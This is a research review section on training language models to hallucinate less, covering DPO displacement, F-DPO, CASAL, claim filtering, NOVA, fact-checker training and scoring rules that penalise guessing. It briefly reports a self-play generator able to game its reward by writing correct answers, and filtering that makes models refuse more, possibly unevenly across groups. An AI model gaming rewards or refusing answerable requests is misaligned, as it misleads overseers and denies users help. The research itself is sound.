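Several studies attribute the drop in the right answer's probability to pairs whose two answers are too similar, according to the overview in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026). The words the answers share could be one cause. If two biographies differ only in a birth year, the text after the year is the same in both. A training step that makes those words less likely in the false biography will probably make them less likely in the true one too, because the context is almost identical.

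The lost probability goes to answers that are in neither half of the pair, and DPO has little control over which ones. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that an answer that never appears in the training pairs gets no preference signal. This displacement may be harmless when a prompt has many good answers, such as a request for a polite email. A question about a birthday has one right answer and hundreds of wrong ones, so displacement is more dangerous there unless the probability goes to "I don't know". *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm* makes a similar point about mathematics, where few responses are correct and DPO has often made models worse.

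The simplest remedy is to add the SFT loss for the right answer, as GenDiE does. If the right answer's probability started at 10%, it is 74% in the second row of the table and 0.5% in the third. The SFT term is then 0.30 for the second row and 5.30 for the third, so the combined loss strongly favours the second. *ACPO* instead keeps the preferred answer's probability roughly steady, so most of the change is in the rejected answer's. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply, and adds a loss term to limit these drops.

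### Where the wrong answers come from

Developers get wrong answers from three main sources. The model's own errors are the most relevant, but someone has to find them. To find errors in biographies, Tian and colleagues used Wikipedia or the model's confidence. Developers can instead change a detail in a correct answer, so they already know which version is wrong. A stronger model can also write plausible mistakes, which takes more computation but produces more varied errors.

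A wrong answer that closely resembles the right one is called a hard negative. Easy negatives teach little, because the model can learn to recognise them by some superficial sign. Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, encountered this problem when they asked strong models to invent names for functions that do not exist. With a simple prompt, the models produced names beginning with "Fake" or "Bogus". A model trained to avoid those names would learn to avoid the words rather than the underlying mistake, so the researchers asked for plausible names instead.

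The right answer in a pair can also cause problems. In the FLAME pilot, a model trained to prefer search-based biographies to its own became much less accurate.

### A large gain without the wrong answers

Erfanian and colleagues studied small models that complete code as a programmer types. Such a model sees the code before and after a gap and writes what is missing. It sometimes calls functions that do not exist or contradicts the surrounding code. In one example, the code adds 1 to a counter before returning it, and according to a comment, the first value returned should be 1. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct started the counter at 1, so the first value returned would have been 2.

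The researchers took about 400,000 gaps from public code in eight programming languages. The line that the developer had written served as the right answer. Three OpenAI models (GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) then wrote wrong versions with four types of error:

- **Method:** an invented but plausible name replaces the name of a real method.
- **Parameter:** a call to a function gains an argument that the function does not accept.
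- **Undefined variable:** a name that the surrounding code never defines replaces a real one.
- **Import:** a fictitious package or component replaces a real one in the line that loads it.

This gave almost 2.5 million usable wrong completions. The researchers selected about 100,000 rows from these, each with a right and a wrong completion, and capped how many could come from any one project or any one combination of language and error type. They tested the trained models on Delulu, a set of 1,950 gaps in seven languages built around the same four errors. The main score is exact match, the share of completions identical to the developer's apart from spacing. It is stricter than a hallucination rate because a different completion that works equally well counts as a failure.

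The main result, a gain of 18.8 percentage points for the 7B model, came from SFT on the right completions alone. Only the comparison runs with DPO and ORPO also used the wrong completions. ORPO combines the SFT loss with a penalty on the odds of the wrong answer.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | Exact match | Exact match after cutting surplus lines |
|---|---|---|
| none | 42.9% | 48.8% |
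| SFT on right completions | 61.7% | 61.8% |
| ORPO on pairs | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| DPO on pairs | 24.2% | 25.8% |

The right-hand column shows that part of the gain came from learning when to stop. The original model often wrote a correct line but continued past the gap, which counts as a failure. When the researchers cut every completion to the length of the developer's, the gain from SFT shrank to 13.0 points. On two other tests, which require blocks of code, the original model then scored higher than the fine-tuned one, 30.1% to 26.3% and 37.6% to 32.9%.

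ORPO's advantage over SFT is the best measure of what the wrong completions added, and it is only 0.7 points for the 7B model and 1.0 for a 3B version. Erfanian and colleagues attribute SFT's success partly to the choice of difficult examples, but the examples in the main run were not selected for difficulty. They also did not compare against training on ordinary lines of code chosen without using wrong completions, so the wrong completions may have contributed nothing to the 18.8-point gain.

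The experiment with single error types supports the same conclusion. Models trained on about 32,000 rows of method, parameter or undefined-variable errors scored 57.3%, 57.0% and 57.1%. The researchers suggest that all three error types teach a model not to invent names. But SFT discards the wrong completions, so all three models learned from the same kind of material, real lines of code from the same pool of gaps. Only the import rows have a different kind of right answer, because the researchers moved the gap to the import line, and the model trained on those rows scored 25.5%.

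Difficulty may still help in choosing which right answers to train on. Three smaller OpenAI models judged the wrong completions without being told they were wrong, and the researchers sorted the rows by how many judges each completion fooled. Models trained on 5,000 easy, medium or hard rows scored 32.7%, 37.4% and 37.7%. All three did worse than the original model, and a model trained on 5,000 unsorted rows scored 18.7%. Results from such small sets seem too erratic to support a firm conclusion. With about 16,600 rows in each group, the scores for easy and hard rows differed by less than 1 point.

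The researchers attribute the DPO model's collapse to completions that run past the gap, but cutting the extra lines raised its score by less than 2 points. Likelihood displacement is another plausible explanation, because the two completions often differ by a single name and an exact match requires the right completion to be more probable than every other possible one. Comparing the probabilities of the right completions before and after DPO would settle which explanation is correct.

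### Where DPO beats imitation

*FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, found the opposite. It used questions that describe a picture mostly correctly but get one detail wrong. For example, if a photograph shows a cat and a door frame, the question might be "Can you see a cat and a pillar?" Models wrongly say yes more often when the question includes more correct details. On one set of images, InternVL-3.5-14B correctly said no to about 80% of simple questions about an absent object, but to only about 20% of the most detailed ones.

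To make training data, another model (Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters) picked phrases from long captions and changed one detail in each, such as a car's yellow bumper to a chrome one. Each version became a question with a right and a wrong answer. The right answer was yes for the true description and no for the altered one, so a model could not do well by always answering no. Xiao and colleagues trained four models with DPO on up to 160,000 of these pairs, with β = 0.1.

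They also compared DPO with SFT on InternVL-3.5-8B. The table shows the share of question pairs for which the model chose the correct one of five options for both the true and the altered description. Random guessing would score 4%.

| Training of InternVL-3.5-8B | Several objects | Several attributes | Several relations | "What" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 74.2% | 71.9% | 49.8% | 25.5% |
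| SFT on right answers | 37.5% | 49.5% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| DPO on pairs | 76.5% | 78.3% | 64.1% | 36.1% |

SFT halved the score on objects and lowered the score on a test of general ability from 68.0% to 63.3%, while DPO left the general score almost unchanged. Training with DPO on altered descriptions alone gave smaller gains, for example 52.4% on relations, so the model also needed training in answering yes.

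These results may disagree with the code study partly because the tests take different forms. A multiple-choice question only requires the right option to be more probable than four others, so it does not matter if both answers in the training pairs have lost probability to other outputs. A code completion must be the most probable of all possible strings. This cannot be the whole explanation, because DPO also reduced hallucinations when the image models wrote their own answers. On one such test, InternVL-3.5-8B's rate fell from 19% to 14%. Still, DPO seems safer for teaching a model to choose between known alternatives than for teaching it to reproduce exact text.

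InternVL-3.5-14B gained most on relations between objects, where DPO raised its score from 47.0% to 71.2%. Among earlier methods for reducing hallucination, LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V, which learn from human preferences, scored 1.1% and 1.6% on the same questions, and RLAIF-V, which learns from another model's feedback, scored 19.2%. These earlier systems start from older and weaker models and use different data, so their lower scores are weak evidence about the training methods.

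Comparing each system with its own base model is fairer. RLAIF-V raised its base model's score from 39.9 to 62.4 on HaloQuest, a test with written answers, but lowered it from 79.0% to 76.3% on DASH, which asks whether an object is present. FINER's training improved the Qwen and InternVL models on both tests. It raised the older LLaVA-1.6 from 44.2 to 63.5 on HaloQuest but lowered it from 58.0% to 57.4% on DASH.

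Researchers can also corrupt the image instead of the text. In a small trial in *GHOST*, Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on generated images that hint at an absent object. This raised its score on POPE, another test of object presence, from 88.7 to 93.2.

### When the preferred answer is the false one

FINER's labels are reliable because the researchers constructed the errors. Ordinary preference data is less reliable, since people and models often prefer a confident, detailed answer to a correct one. Chaduvula and colleagues give the example of an annotator who prefers "The capital of Australia is Sydney, its largest and most iconic city" to a plain "Canberra", which would lead DPO to train the model to say Sydney.

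Their method, F-DPO, labels each answer in a pair as factual or hallucinated and makes two changes. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. If the preferred answer is factual and the rejected one hallucinated, it also subtracts a penalty λ inside the loss:

loss = −log σ(β × (r(right) − r(wrong) − λ))

Other pairs keep the ordinary DPO loss. Chaduvula and colleagues set λ to 100. With β = 0.1, the pair with log-ratios of +2 and −3 then has a loss of 9.5 instead of 0.474. The size of each training step is proportional to 1 − σ(...), which rises from 0.38 to almost 1 for this pair. Ordinary DPO takes smaller steps once the model clearly favours the right answer, but F-DPO keeps taking large ones until the difference in log-ratios approaches 100. The loss still depends only on that difference, so F-DPO does not protect against displacement.

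The researchers built 45,000 pairs of answers from Skywork, a public preference dataset, and from correct answers to which a model had added two or three errors. Only the preferred answer was factual in 20,000 pairs, both answers were factual in 15,000, and neither was in 10,000. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels and also scored the trained models' answers to held-out prompts on a scale of 0 to 10. Answers below 5 counted as hallucinations.

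| Hallucination rate | Before training | DPO | DPO with swaps | Penalty only | F-DPO (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.8% |

Ordinary DPO made four of these five models hallucinate more, which supports the concern about preference data. Swapping the mislabelled pairs helped every model, and the penalty usually helped more. But the method does not always work. Gemma-2-2B, one of two smaller models in the study, hallucinated on 9.8% of prompts before training and 11.6% after F-DPO.

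The scores also measure more than factual accuracy. GPT-4o-mini labelled the training data under instructions to count vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated. When it scored the trained models' answers to a request to break into encrypted communications, it gave 9 out of 10 for factuality to a refusal and 1 to an answer that went along with the request, on the grounds that this was illegal and unethical. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect more thorough or more cautious answers.

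TruthfulQA does not depend on this judge. Qwen2.5-14B's multiple-choice accuracy on it was 50.0% before training, 58.5% after F-DPO and 47.2% after ordinary DPO. This is better evidence that correcting the labels makes a model more truthful, although it comes from only one model.

A single right-or-wrong label also suits a short answer better than a biography, where most claims may be true even if some are false. Mask-DPO, an earlier method, labels smaller parts of an answer for this reason.

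### Labels from several unreliable judges

Automatic measures of a summary's faithfulness to its source make many mistakes. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, tried to get usable labels by combining two such measures. SBERTScore compares the meaning of the summary's sentences with that of the document's, and SummaC uses a model to estimate whether one text follows from another. Because their scores are on different scales, Ye and colleagues used each measure only to decide which of two summaries was better. They discarded the pairs on which the measures disagreed, which were between 27% and 37% of the total.

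The model being trained wrote both summaries in each pair. One was the most probable summary found by a search over several candidates. The other was either the runner-up from that search or the result of always choosing the most probable next word. The two usually had very similar wording. The researchers then trained four models with DPO on news articles and Reddit posts, and tested them with AlignScore, a third measure of faithfulness.

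BART, a 2020 summarisation model with 406 million parameters, improved from 61.9 to 86.6 on the news articles. That is about where Llama-3.2-3B started, at 86.1, before it rose to 88.7. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gained less than a point. Training on general human preferences instead lowered BART's score on Reddit posts from 84.9 to 73.1, another sign that such preferences give too little weight to accuracy.

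Training with both measures always made the Llama and DeepSeek models more faithful, whereas training with only one sometimes made them less faithful than before. Discarding cases where the measures disagreed raised the score further in 11 of 16 comparisons and lowered it in five, mostly on Reddit posts with the older models.

Ye and colleagues also tested how similar the two summaries in each pair should be. Training BART on pairs with a similarity of 0.94 gave an AlignScore of 86.6, while pairs with a similarity of 0.35 gave 72.0. Two very different summaries vary in style, length and content, so a model can learn to tell them apart by those features instead of by accuracy. When the summaries differ by only a few words, the error accounts for most of the difference the model can learn from.

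This seems to conflict with research that treats similar pairs as the main cause of displacement. The two findings may be compatible, because a document has many faithful summaries. If training makes both summaries in a pair less likely, the model can still produce another good one, but it has no such alternative when a question has only one correct answer.

Similar pairs also need accurate labels. An earlier method assumed that the summary from the search was always better. This method left BART's score almost unchanged at 62.0 with the pairs at 0.94 similarity, and lowered it to 36.3 with another set at 0.83. With Ye and colleagues' labels, the second set produced a score of 86.1.

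The summaries were more faithful after DPO, but GPT-4o-mini rated the earlier ones higher for overall quality in seven of eight comparisons, often because they contained more detail.

### Contrast inside the network

All the methods so far change the probability a model assigns to text. A model can also learn from differences between its internal representations. CLIFF, a 2021 method by Shuyang Cao and Lu Wang, trained a summarization model to represent correct summaries similarly to one another and differently from corrupted ones.

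Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) at Meta contrast questions instead of answers. Their method, CASAL (contrastive activation steering for amortized learning), trains a model to answer the questions it knows and abstain on the rest. It has three steps:

1. The model answers each question ten times. If at least seven answers are right, the question counts as known, and if at least seven are wrong, it counts as unknown. The remaining questions are left out.
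2. At one layer, the researchers record the activations at the last token of each question and average them separately for known and unknown questions. The difference between the two averages is a direction from known to unknown.
3. They set a target for each question by moving its activations further along that direction if it is unknown, and the opposite way if it is known. They then train part of that one layer to produce the targets.

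If a is the layer's activations for a question and t is the target, the loss is

loss = average of ‖t − a‖² over unknown questions + the same average over known questions

Adding such a direction while a model runs is called steering, and researchers had already used it to make models abstain. CASAL trains the shift into the model's parameters, so it doesn't have to be added at run time. The training examples need no written answers, because the model already tends to abstain when its activations are far enough towards the unknown side.

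Yang and colleagues compared CASAL with SFT, DPO and GRPO, which were all trained with LoRA. The table shows results for models trained on TriviaQA questions based on Wikipedia and tested on questions based on other web pages. The hallucination rate is the share of unknown questions that the model tried to answer.

| Training | Hallucination rate | Known questions refused | Accuracy on known questions |
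|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50.7% | 7.9% | 95.8% |
| SFT | 35.4% | 15.1% | 90.3% |
| DPO | 33.8% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| GRPO | 33.1% | 18.1% | 87.3% |
| CASAL | 32.4% | 11.7% | 90.1% |

CASAL's hallucination rate is only slightly lower than its rivals', and on PopQA, another set of short factual questions, all four methods ended within 1.5 points of each other. CASAL's clearer benefit on TriviaQA is that it refused fewer questions the model could answer. When the researchers trained on TriviaQA and tested on a different dataset, EntityQA, CASAL's hallucination rate was 11.7%, compared with 23.1% for SFT and 18.3% for DPO. It refused 13.8% of known questions, compared with 29.8% for SFT and 22.0% for DPO. The reported drop from the untrained model is less trustworthy, because the untrained hallucination rate and accuracy given for EntityQA are identical to those for TriviaQA.

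With 640 training questions, CASAL matched or beat the other methods trained on 12,800. It also needed about a thirtieth of LoRA's computation per token, because training involves a single layer and a single position in the text. That figure excludes the computation for generating the ten answers per question, which SFT and DPO also need to identify the questions the model should decline.

Yang and colleagues tested only short answers. A biography mixes claims the model can get right with claims it can't, so a single shift at the end of the question could make the model refuse the whole request but could not make it leave out only the second kind.

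## Which machine-written training examples should be kept?

A filter can cut the doubtful claims from a biography and keep the rest for training. To find the doubtful claims, a developer can check whether each one is true against a trusted document. Alternatively, the developer can use the model's activations or repeated answers to test whether the model already treats the claim as correct.

The tests give the same result for most claims but differ on true facts the model never learned and falsehoods it has learned. Because training on unfamiliar facts can itself cause hallucinations, the belief test could produce a more accurate model even though it keeps some false claims.

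### Truth or belief

Newman and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, ran an experiment that separates the two tests. They used three open chat models from 2023 and 2024 (Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-it) and three kinds of text: biographies, plot summaries and explanations of medical terms. For each subject they had a "gold" text from Wikipedia and ten texts that the model had generated itself. They then rebuilt the texts claim by claim:

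1. Mistral-7B splits a text into atomic claims.
2. A filter accepts or rejects each claim. The external filter is MiniCheck, a small model that estimates whether a document supports a claim. The internal filter is a probe on the activations that a claim produces in a middle layer of the model being trained.
3. Llama-3-8B merges the accepted claims into a paragraph. If no claims are left, a short refusal takes the place of the text.

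The probe rejected more claims than MiniCheck did, and shorter texts tend to score higher for accuracy. To control for length, Newman and colleagues counted the claims accepted for each text under each combination of source and filter, then cut every version of the text to the lowest count. They kept the claims that the filter scored highest, or the first claims for unfiltered Wikipedia text. As a further control, they randomly selected the same number of claims from the generated texts.

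The table shows the results for Mistral-7B on biographies of people who were not in the training data. MiniCheck also did the scoring.

| Training text | Claims supported | Claims per biography | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia, internal filter | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| generated, random filter | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
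| generated, external filter | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| generated, internal filter | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

The random filter produced about half of the total improvement, although it selected claims without checking whether they were true. Much of that probably comes from shorter answers, but some may come from learning when to refuse. The random filter matched the other filters' claim counts, so its training data also included refusals for people about whom they had kept no claims. The external filter added 16 percentage points over this control, and the internal one added 23.

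Although Wikipedia was the more accurate source, training on it produced less accurate models than training on generated text with the external filter. The gap was 4 to 33 points across all three models and kinds of text. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Newman and colleagues trained on the Wikipedia text for ten times as many steps to make up for having only one text per subject. Unfamiliar facts do more damage as a model memorises them, so the longer training may have widened the gap.

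The best evidence that belief matters comes from using the internal filter on Wikipedia text. The experiment treats every claim in that text as true, so the probe could only change which true claims were used for training. Filtering still raised the share of supported claims from 54.9% to 66.9% in Mistral's biographies, and from 34.4% to 64.8% in its plot summaries. For Llama-2's biographies, however, the probe rejected every claim from Wikipedia, leaving nothing to train on.

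On generated text, the internal filter beat the external one by 1.4 to 7.9 points in eight of nine comparisons and tied in the ninth, even though the training data it kept was less accurate. MiniCheck classified only 85.6% of the claims that the probe kept for Mistral's biographies as supported, compared with 100%, by definition, for the externally filtered text.

The probe learned from MiniCheck's verdicts on claims about 250 other people, so the internal filter predicts MiniCheck's verdict from the model's activations. It may work better than MiniCheck because those activations also reflect how well the model has learned a fact, the explanation Newman and colleagues favour.

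Another possible reason is that the probe prefers vague claims. Among claims about George Washington, only the probe accepted "His mother remarried", and only MiniCheck accepted that he was born at Popes Creek Landing. For the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer, only the probe accepted "Von Raumer died", and only MiniCheck accepted that he became a professor at the University of Halle. The length control cannot correct for this because it counts each claim as one, whether vague or specific.

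Results on TriviaQA fit the second explanation, since a one-fact answer leaves little room for vagueness. The external filter did slightly better than the internal one there, with 72.9% against 71.0% for Mistral and 65.8% against 64.8% for Llama-2. Training Mistral on the correct reference answers lowered its accuracy from 68.3% to 44.2%. Generated text therefore seems to be the safer source for both short and long answers, but only the long-answer results favor the internal filter.

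### Selecting whole examples by familiarity

General instruction data covers too many kinds of request for claim-by-claim rebuilding to be practical. In *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead select whole examples with a filter called NOVA. They tested it on Alpaca, which has 52,002 instructions with answers from an older OpenAI model, and on a version with answers from GPT-4. NOVA measures how close an answer is to what the model being fine-tuned would write without further training, but doesn't check whether the answer is true.

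The model, usually Llama-3-8B, first writes ten answers to each instruction. NOVA represents each answer as a point, using the last layer's activations at the final token, and measures how far apart the points are:

spread = ½ log det Σ + constant

Σ is the covariance matrix of the ten points, and its determinant grows with the volume they occupy. Ten answers with similar meanings should lie close together, so the determinant should be small.

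NOVA then compares the ten answers with the one in the dataset. It groups the ten by meaning, as An and Xu do, and finds the group that best matches the dataset's answer. If that group contains six of the ten answers, the match is 0.6. If no answer agrees with the dataset, it is 0. The familiarity score is

familiarity = match / spread

so an example scores highest when the model answers consistently and agrees with the dataset.

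A familiar example can still be badly written or too simple to teach much. Si and colleagues therefore trained a quality scorer on 3,751 Alpaca examples that language experts had revised, using the amount of revision to judge the original's quality. Their method, NOVA, averages each example's familiarity and quality ranks and keeps the top 5%, 10% or 15%.

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B trained on the GPT-4 answers. Each filter kept 5% of the examples. Nuggets is an earlier filter that favours examples that help a model with other tasks when placed in its prompt. MT-Bench is a test of instruction following.

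| Examples used | FActScore, biographies | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| all | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| chosen by quality alone | 43.7 | 65.2 |
| chosen by Nuggets | 47.2 | 66.2 |
| chosen by familiarity alone | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| chosen by NOVA (both) | 50.5 | 64.6 |

Selecting examples by familiarity alone reduced hallucination most but made the model much worse at following instructions. Selecting for quality as well restored that ability but lowered FActScore by about five points. The model trained on NOVA's selection made 33.8 claims per biography, compared with 32.0 after training on all the data, so its gain did not come from shorter answers.

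The measured benefit of familiarity depends on the comparison. Adding it to the quality scorer gained 6.8 points, but NOVA beat Nuggets by only 3.3. The main comparison also has no baseline trained on a random 5% of the data, which would show the effect of training on less. NOVA's advantage shrank as it kept more examples, and its FActScore fell from 48.1 with 10% of the data to 46.9 with 15%. NOVA also helped a larger model, raising Llama-3-70B's score from 53.7 to 60.9.

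The matching step suits questions with a definite answer. Ten short stories written for the same prompt will rarely imply one another, so NOVA would probably treat a request for a story as unfamiliar even though it requires no facts. This may be one reason selecting by familiarity alone hurt instruction following so much. FLAME avoids the problem by first identifying the instructions that need factual answers. NOVA also takes a lot of computation, since filtering Alpaca means generating about 520,000 answers before training begins.

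### When unknown examples are the useful ones

Yeo, Ferdinan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-training Large Language Models through Knowledge Detection*, instead kept the examples that a model got wrong. They used TinyLlama-1.1B, Llama-2 7B and Llama-2 13B, with 5,780 questions that GPT-3.5 had written from Wikipedia articles. After SFT on mostly self-written answers, the model answered each question twice, once with the relevant passage and once without it. DPO then trained it to prefer the answer written with the passage.

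One question asks for the lead single from Fiona Apple's album *Fetch the Bolt Cutters*. With the passage the model names "Shameika", which is right, and from memory it names "Criminal", an older song. Two filters decide whether to keep such a pair, using a small model that estimates the probability that two answers contradict each other:

- **Consistency.** The model writes ten more answers with the passage in view. If they contradict the preferred answer with an average probability above 0.5, the pair is discarded as unreliable.
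- **Knowledge.** The model also writes ten answers from memory. The pair is kept only if these contradict the preferred answer with an average probability above 0.5. The answer that contradicts it most becomes the rejected one.

For Llama-2 7B, the filters kept 2,379 of the 5,780 questions. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers with the SFT model's on 200 questions about other articles, using the source passage as a reference. It judged the trained model more truthful on 40.4% of questions and less truthful on 9.9%.

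Filtering also limited the damage to other abilities. Llama-2 7B averaged 53.1% on five general benchmarks after SFT, 53.3% after DPO on the filtered pairs, and 50.9% after DPO on the full, unfiltered set. Both DPO runs lasted 300 steps, so longer training does not explain the difference.

NOVA would discard the Fiona Apple example and Yeo and colleagues would keep it, but their results are compatible because NOVA selects examples for SFT and Yeo and colleagues select them for DPO. SFT on a fact that the model can't connect to anything it knows teaches it to guess. In DPO, a question the model already answers correctly often produces two acceptable answers, and training then makes one of them less likely. Keeping questions the model can't answer ensures that most pairs contain a real mistake.

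The definition of "unknown" also differs from SLiCK's. A fact that the model gets right in four of ten attempts could still pass the knowledge filter as unknown, but it counts as at least WeaklyKnown under SLiCK. Some of the selected facts may therefore be partly known, and Gekhman and colleagues found such facts useful for training.

The collapse in the FLAME pilot after DPO on search-based biographies is harder to reconcile with Yeo's results, because the preferred answers in Yeo's method also come from a model with access to a source. But those answers address narrow questions, so each pair differs in fewer ways than two biographies do, and the SFT stage had already included examples of answering from a passage. The outcomes are also hard to compare, because GPT-4 could rate a more cautious answer with fewer facts higher, whereas FActScore counts false claims.

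The gain depended on the passages. Yeo and colleagues also trained without them, treating the model's most consistent answer as preferred and its least consistent as rejected. Llama-2 7B then won 25.4% of comparisons and lost 22.8%, and the 13B model lost slightly more than it won.

### How the external checkers are made

A truth filter can only be as accurate as its checker. On about 3,000 human-labelled claims, MiniCheck correctly judged 83.1% and GPT-4o 84.3%, so each got about one in six wrong. Newer checkers do better, partly because their developers filter the synthetic data used to train them.

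Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge whether a document supports a claim and to explain its verdict. Public datasets supplied documents and claims with known labels. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, wrote its reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for each pair. Three filters then helped to reduce the training data from 52,000 examples to 28,000:

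- **Correct label.** The example stays only if DeepSeek's verdict matches the known label.
- **Useful explanation.** It stays only if reading the explanation makes the untrained Llama model more confident in the correct label.
- **Variety.** A program sorts the examples into clusters and takes the most central one from each. A candidate stays only if placing it in the prompt makes Llama more confident in the correct label for at least half of these central examples.

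Training then continues with reinforcement learning. The model receives one reward for a correct verdict and another if its explanation leads an untrained Llama model to the correct verdict.

The table shows the effect of removing each filter. The score is macro-F1 averaged over 12 tests. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to performance on supported and unsupported claims. The next column is the standard deviation across those tests. GPT-4.1 rated the explanations.

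| Filters used | Average score | Variation between tests | Explanation rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 86.4 | 4.6 | 90.4 |
| no label filter | 83.5 | 5.3 | 86.0 |
| no explanation filter | 85.8 | 4.8 | 83.4 |
| no variety filter | 85.0 | 6.4 | 89.3 |
| none | 81.2 | 6.7 | 82.3 |

The label filter improved accuracy the most, but it can keep too many easy claims because DeepSeek is more likely to judge those correctly. The variety filter is meant to correct this, and results varied more across the tests without it. It may still miss unusual cases, because an example that helps with only one rare type of error would fail the requirement to help with half of the clusters.

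FaithLens scored slightly higher on average than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (86.1) and clearly higher than a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck (80.7). Checking 1,200 claims cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. For a developer filtering millions of claims, the difference in price matters far more than the difference in accuracy.

In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) produce harder examples as their hallucination detector improves, instead of selecting from a fixed set. They start with two copies of the same model. One, the detector, first learns from human-labelled answers. The other, the generator, reads a question and a document and writes an answer that the document does not support.

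The detector checks each of these answers ten times. The generator's reward is the share of checks in which the detector misses the hallucination, or 0 if it misses every time. A hallucination caught three times out of ten gives a reward of 0.7. This favours hallucinations that are hard but not impossible to detect. The researchers then freeze the generator and train the detector on its hallucinations, mixed with faithful answers from the original model, before starting another round.

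The generator can exploit this reward by writing a correct answer, which the detector will rarely flag. An answer is therefore rewarded only if it omits the known correct answer or mentions a name or other entity that appears in neither the question nor the document. Refusals and empty answers are penalized. Without the two requirements, none of the ten answers the researchers checked by hand was a real hallucination. With all the safeguards, nine out of ten were. The sample is tiny, but it suggests some of the detector's training labels are still wrong.

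On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 tests, a detector built on Qwen3-4B rose from 82.5 to 83.8 after one round and 84.4 after two. When Yang and colleagues kept the generator fixed, the score rose to 83.3 and then fell to 73.6, possibly because the detector learned patterns specific to that generator instead of general signs of hallucination. This drop is stronger evidence for updating the generator than the 1.9-point gain. FaithLens scores higher, averaging about 87 on the same tests, but it is twice the size and learned from a much stronger model.

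Yang and colleagues' method relies on human labels to start the detector and on a question set with known answers to check the generator, although they describe it as free of external supervision. The internal filter also needed external supervision, because its probe depended on MiniCheck's verdicts.

Better training data may not fix every weakness of a checker. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *MARCH* of confirmation bias, in which a model that checks an answer against evidence repeats the answer's mistakes. Huang, Wen and colleagues found in *RLSeek* that checkers that reason before giving a verdict tend to be wrong when their reasoning does not quote the source or compare the claim with it. A developer could therefore discard verdicts without a relevant quotation, though some of those verdicts would be correct.

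### What filtering discards

The most visible loss is detail. Before training, Mistral-7B made about 19 supported claims and 44 unsupported ones per biography. After training on its own internally filtered text, it made about eight supported claims and two or three unsupported ones, and it refused 29% of requests.

Two annotators rated 100 of these biographies for detail from 0 to 2, ignoring accuracy. Excluding the 17 refusals, the average was 1.1. One biography that scored 0 read, in full, "Kurt Eberhard came to prominence." It still counts as a success when biographies are judged by their share of supported claims. Some of the loss also came from the length control, which cut every text to suit the strictest filter. Outside an experiment, a developer could skip that step and keep more of the accepted claims.

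Filtering also made the training text more repetitive. Newman and colleagues measured this by compressing the text, since repetitive text compresses further. The biographies used to train Mistral shrank by a factor of 2.79 when they came from Wikipedia, 2.97 when they were generated and passed through the external filter, and 3.11 when they were generated and passed through the internal one. The differences are small, and Newman and colleagues doubt that they explain the gains in accuracy. However, the experiment covered only one round of training, and repeating the process on each new model's output could reduce variety further.

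The internal filter's advantage over the external one was generally largest for people and works that seldom appear in a large public collection of training text, although it was more even for medical terms. A model knows least about rare subjects, so the filter leaves little to train on and often substitutes a refusal. Newman and colleagues warn that a model may know less about people of some genders or ethnic groups and learn to refuse requests about them more often. A developer would need to compare refusal rates between groups to detect this, because the share of supported claims would not show it.

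## How is a model taught to say that it does not know?

The Mistral models trained on filtered biographies refused more than a quarter of requests, but this was a by-product of the filtering. Other methods teach refusal directly and have to overcome the model's strong incentive to guess.

### Why guessing pays

Most benchmarks give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues show that abstaining is never the best policy on these benchmarks, since even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average.

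Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a model grades replies from 1 to 10, and under the grading instructions an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair reply that contains a hallucination. They therefore doubt that new hallucination tests will help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

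Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. A model with probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

points from answering, which is more than 0 only if p is above 50%. To set the threshold at some other level t, the grader deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, because

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0 exactly when p > t.

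A threshold of 90% requires a penalty of 9 points, and a threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3. (The paper gives 2 for the second case, but that corresponds to a threshold of 67%.)

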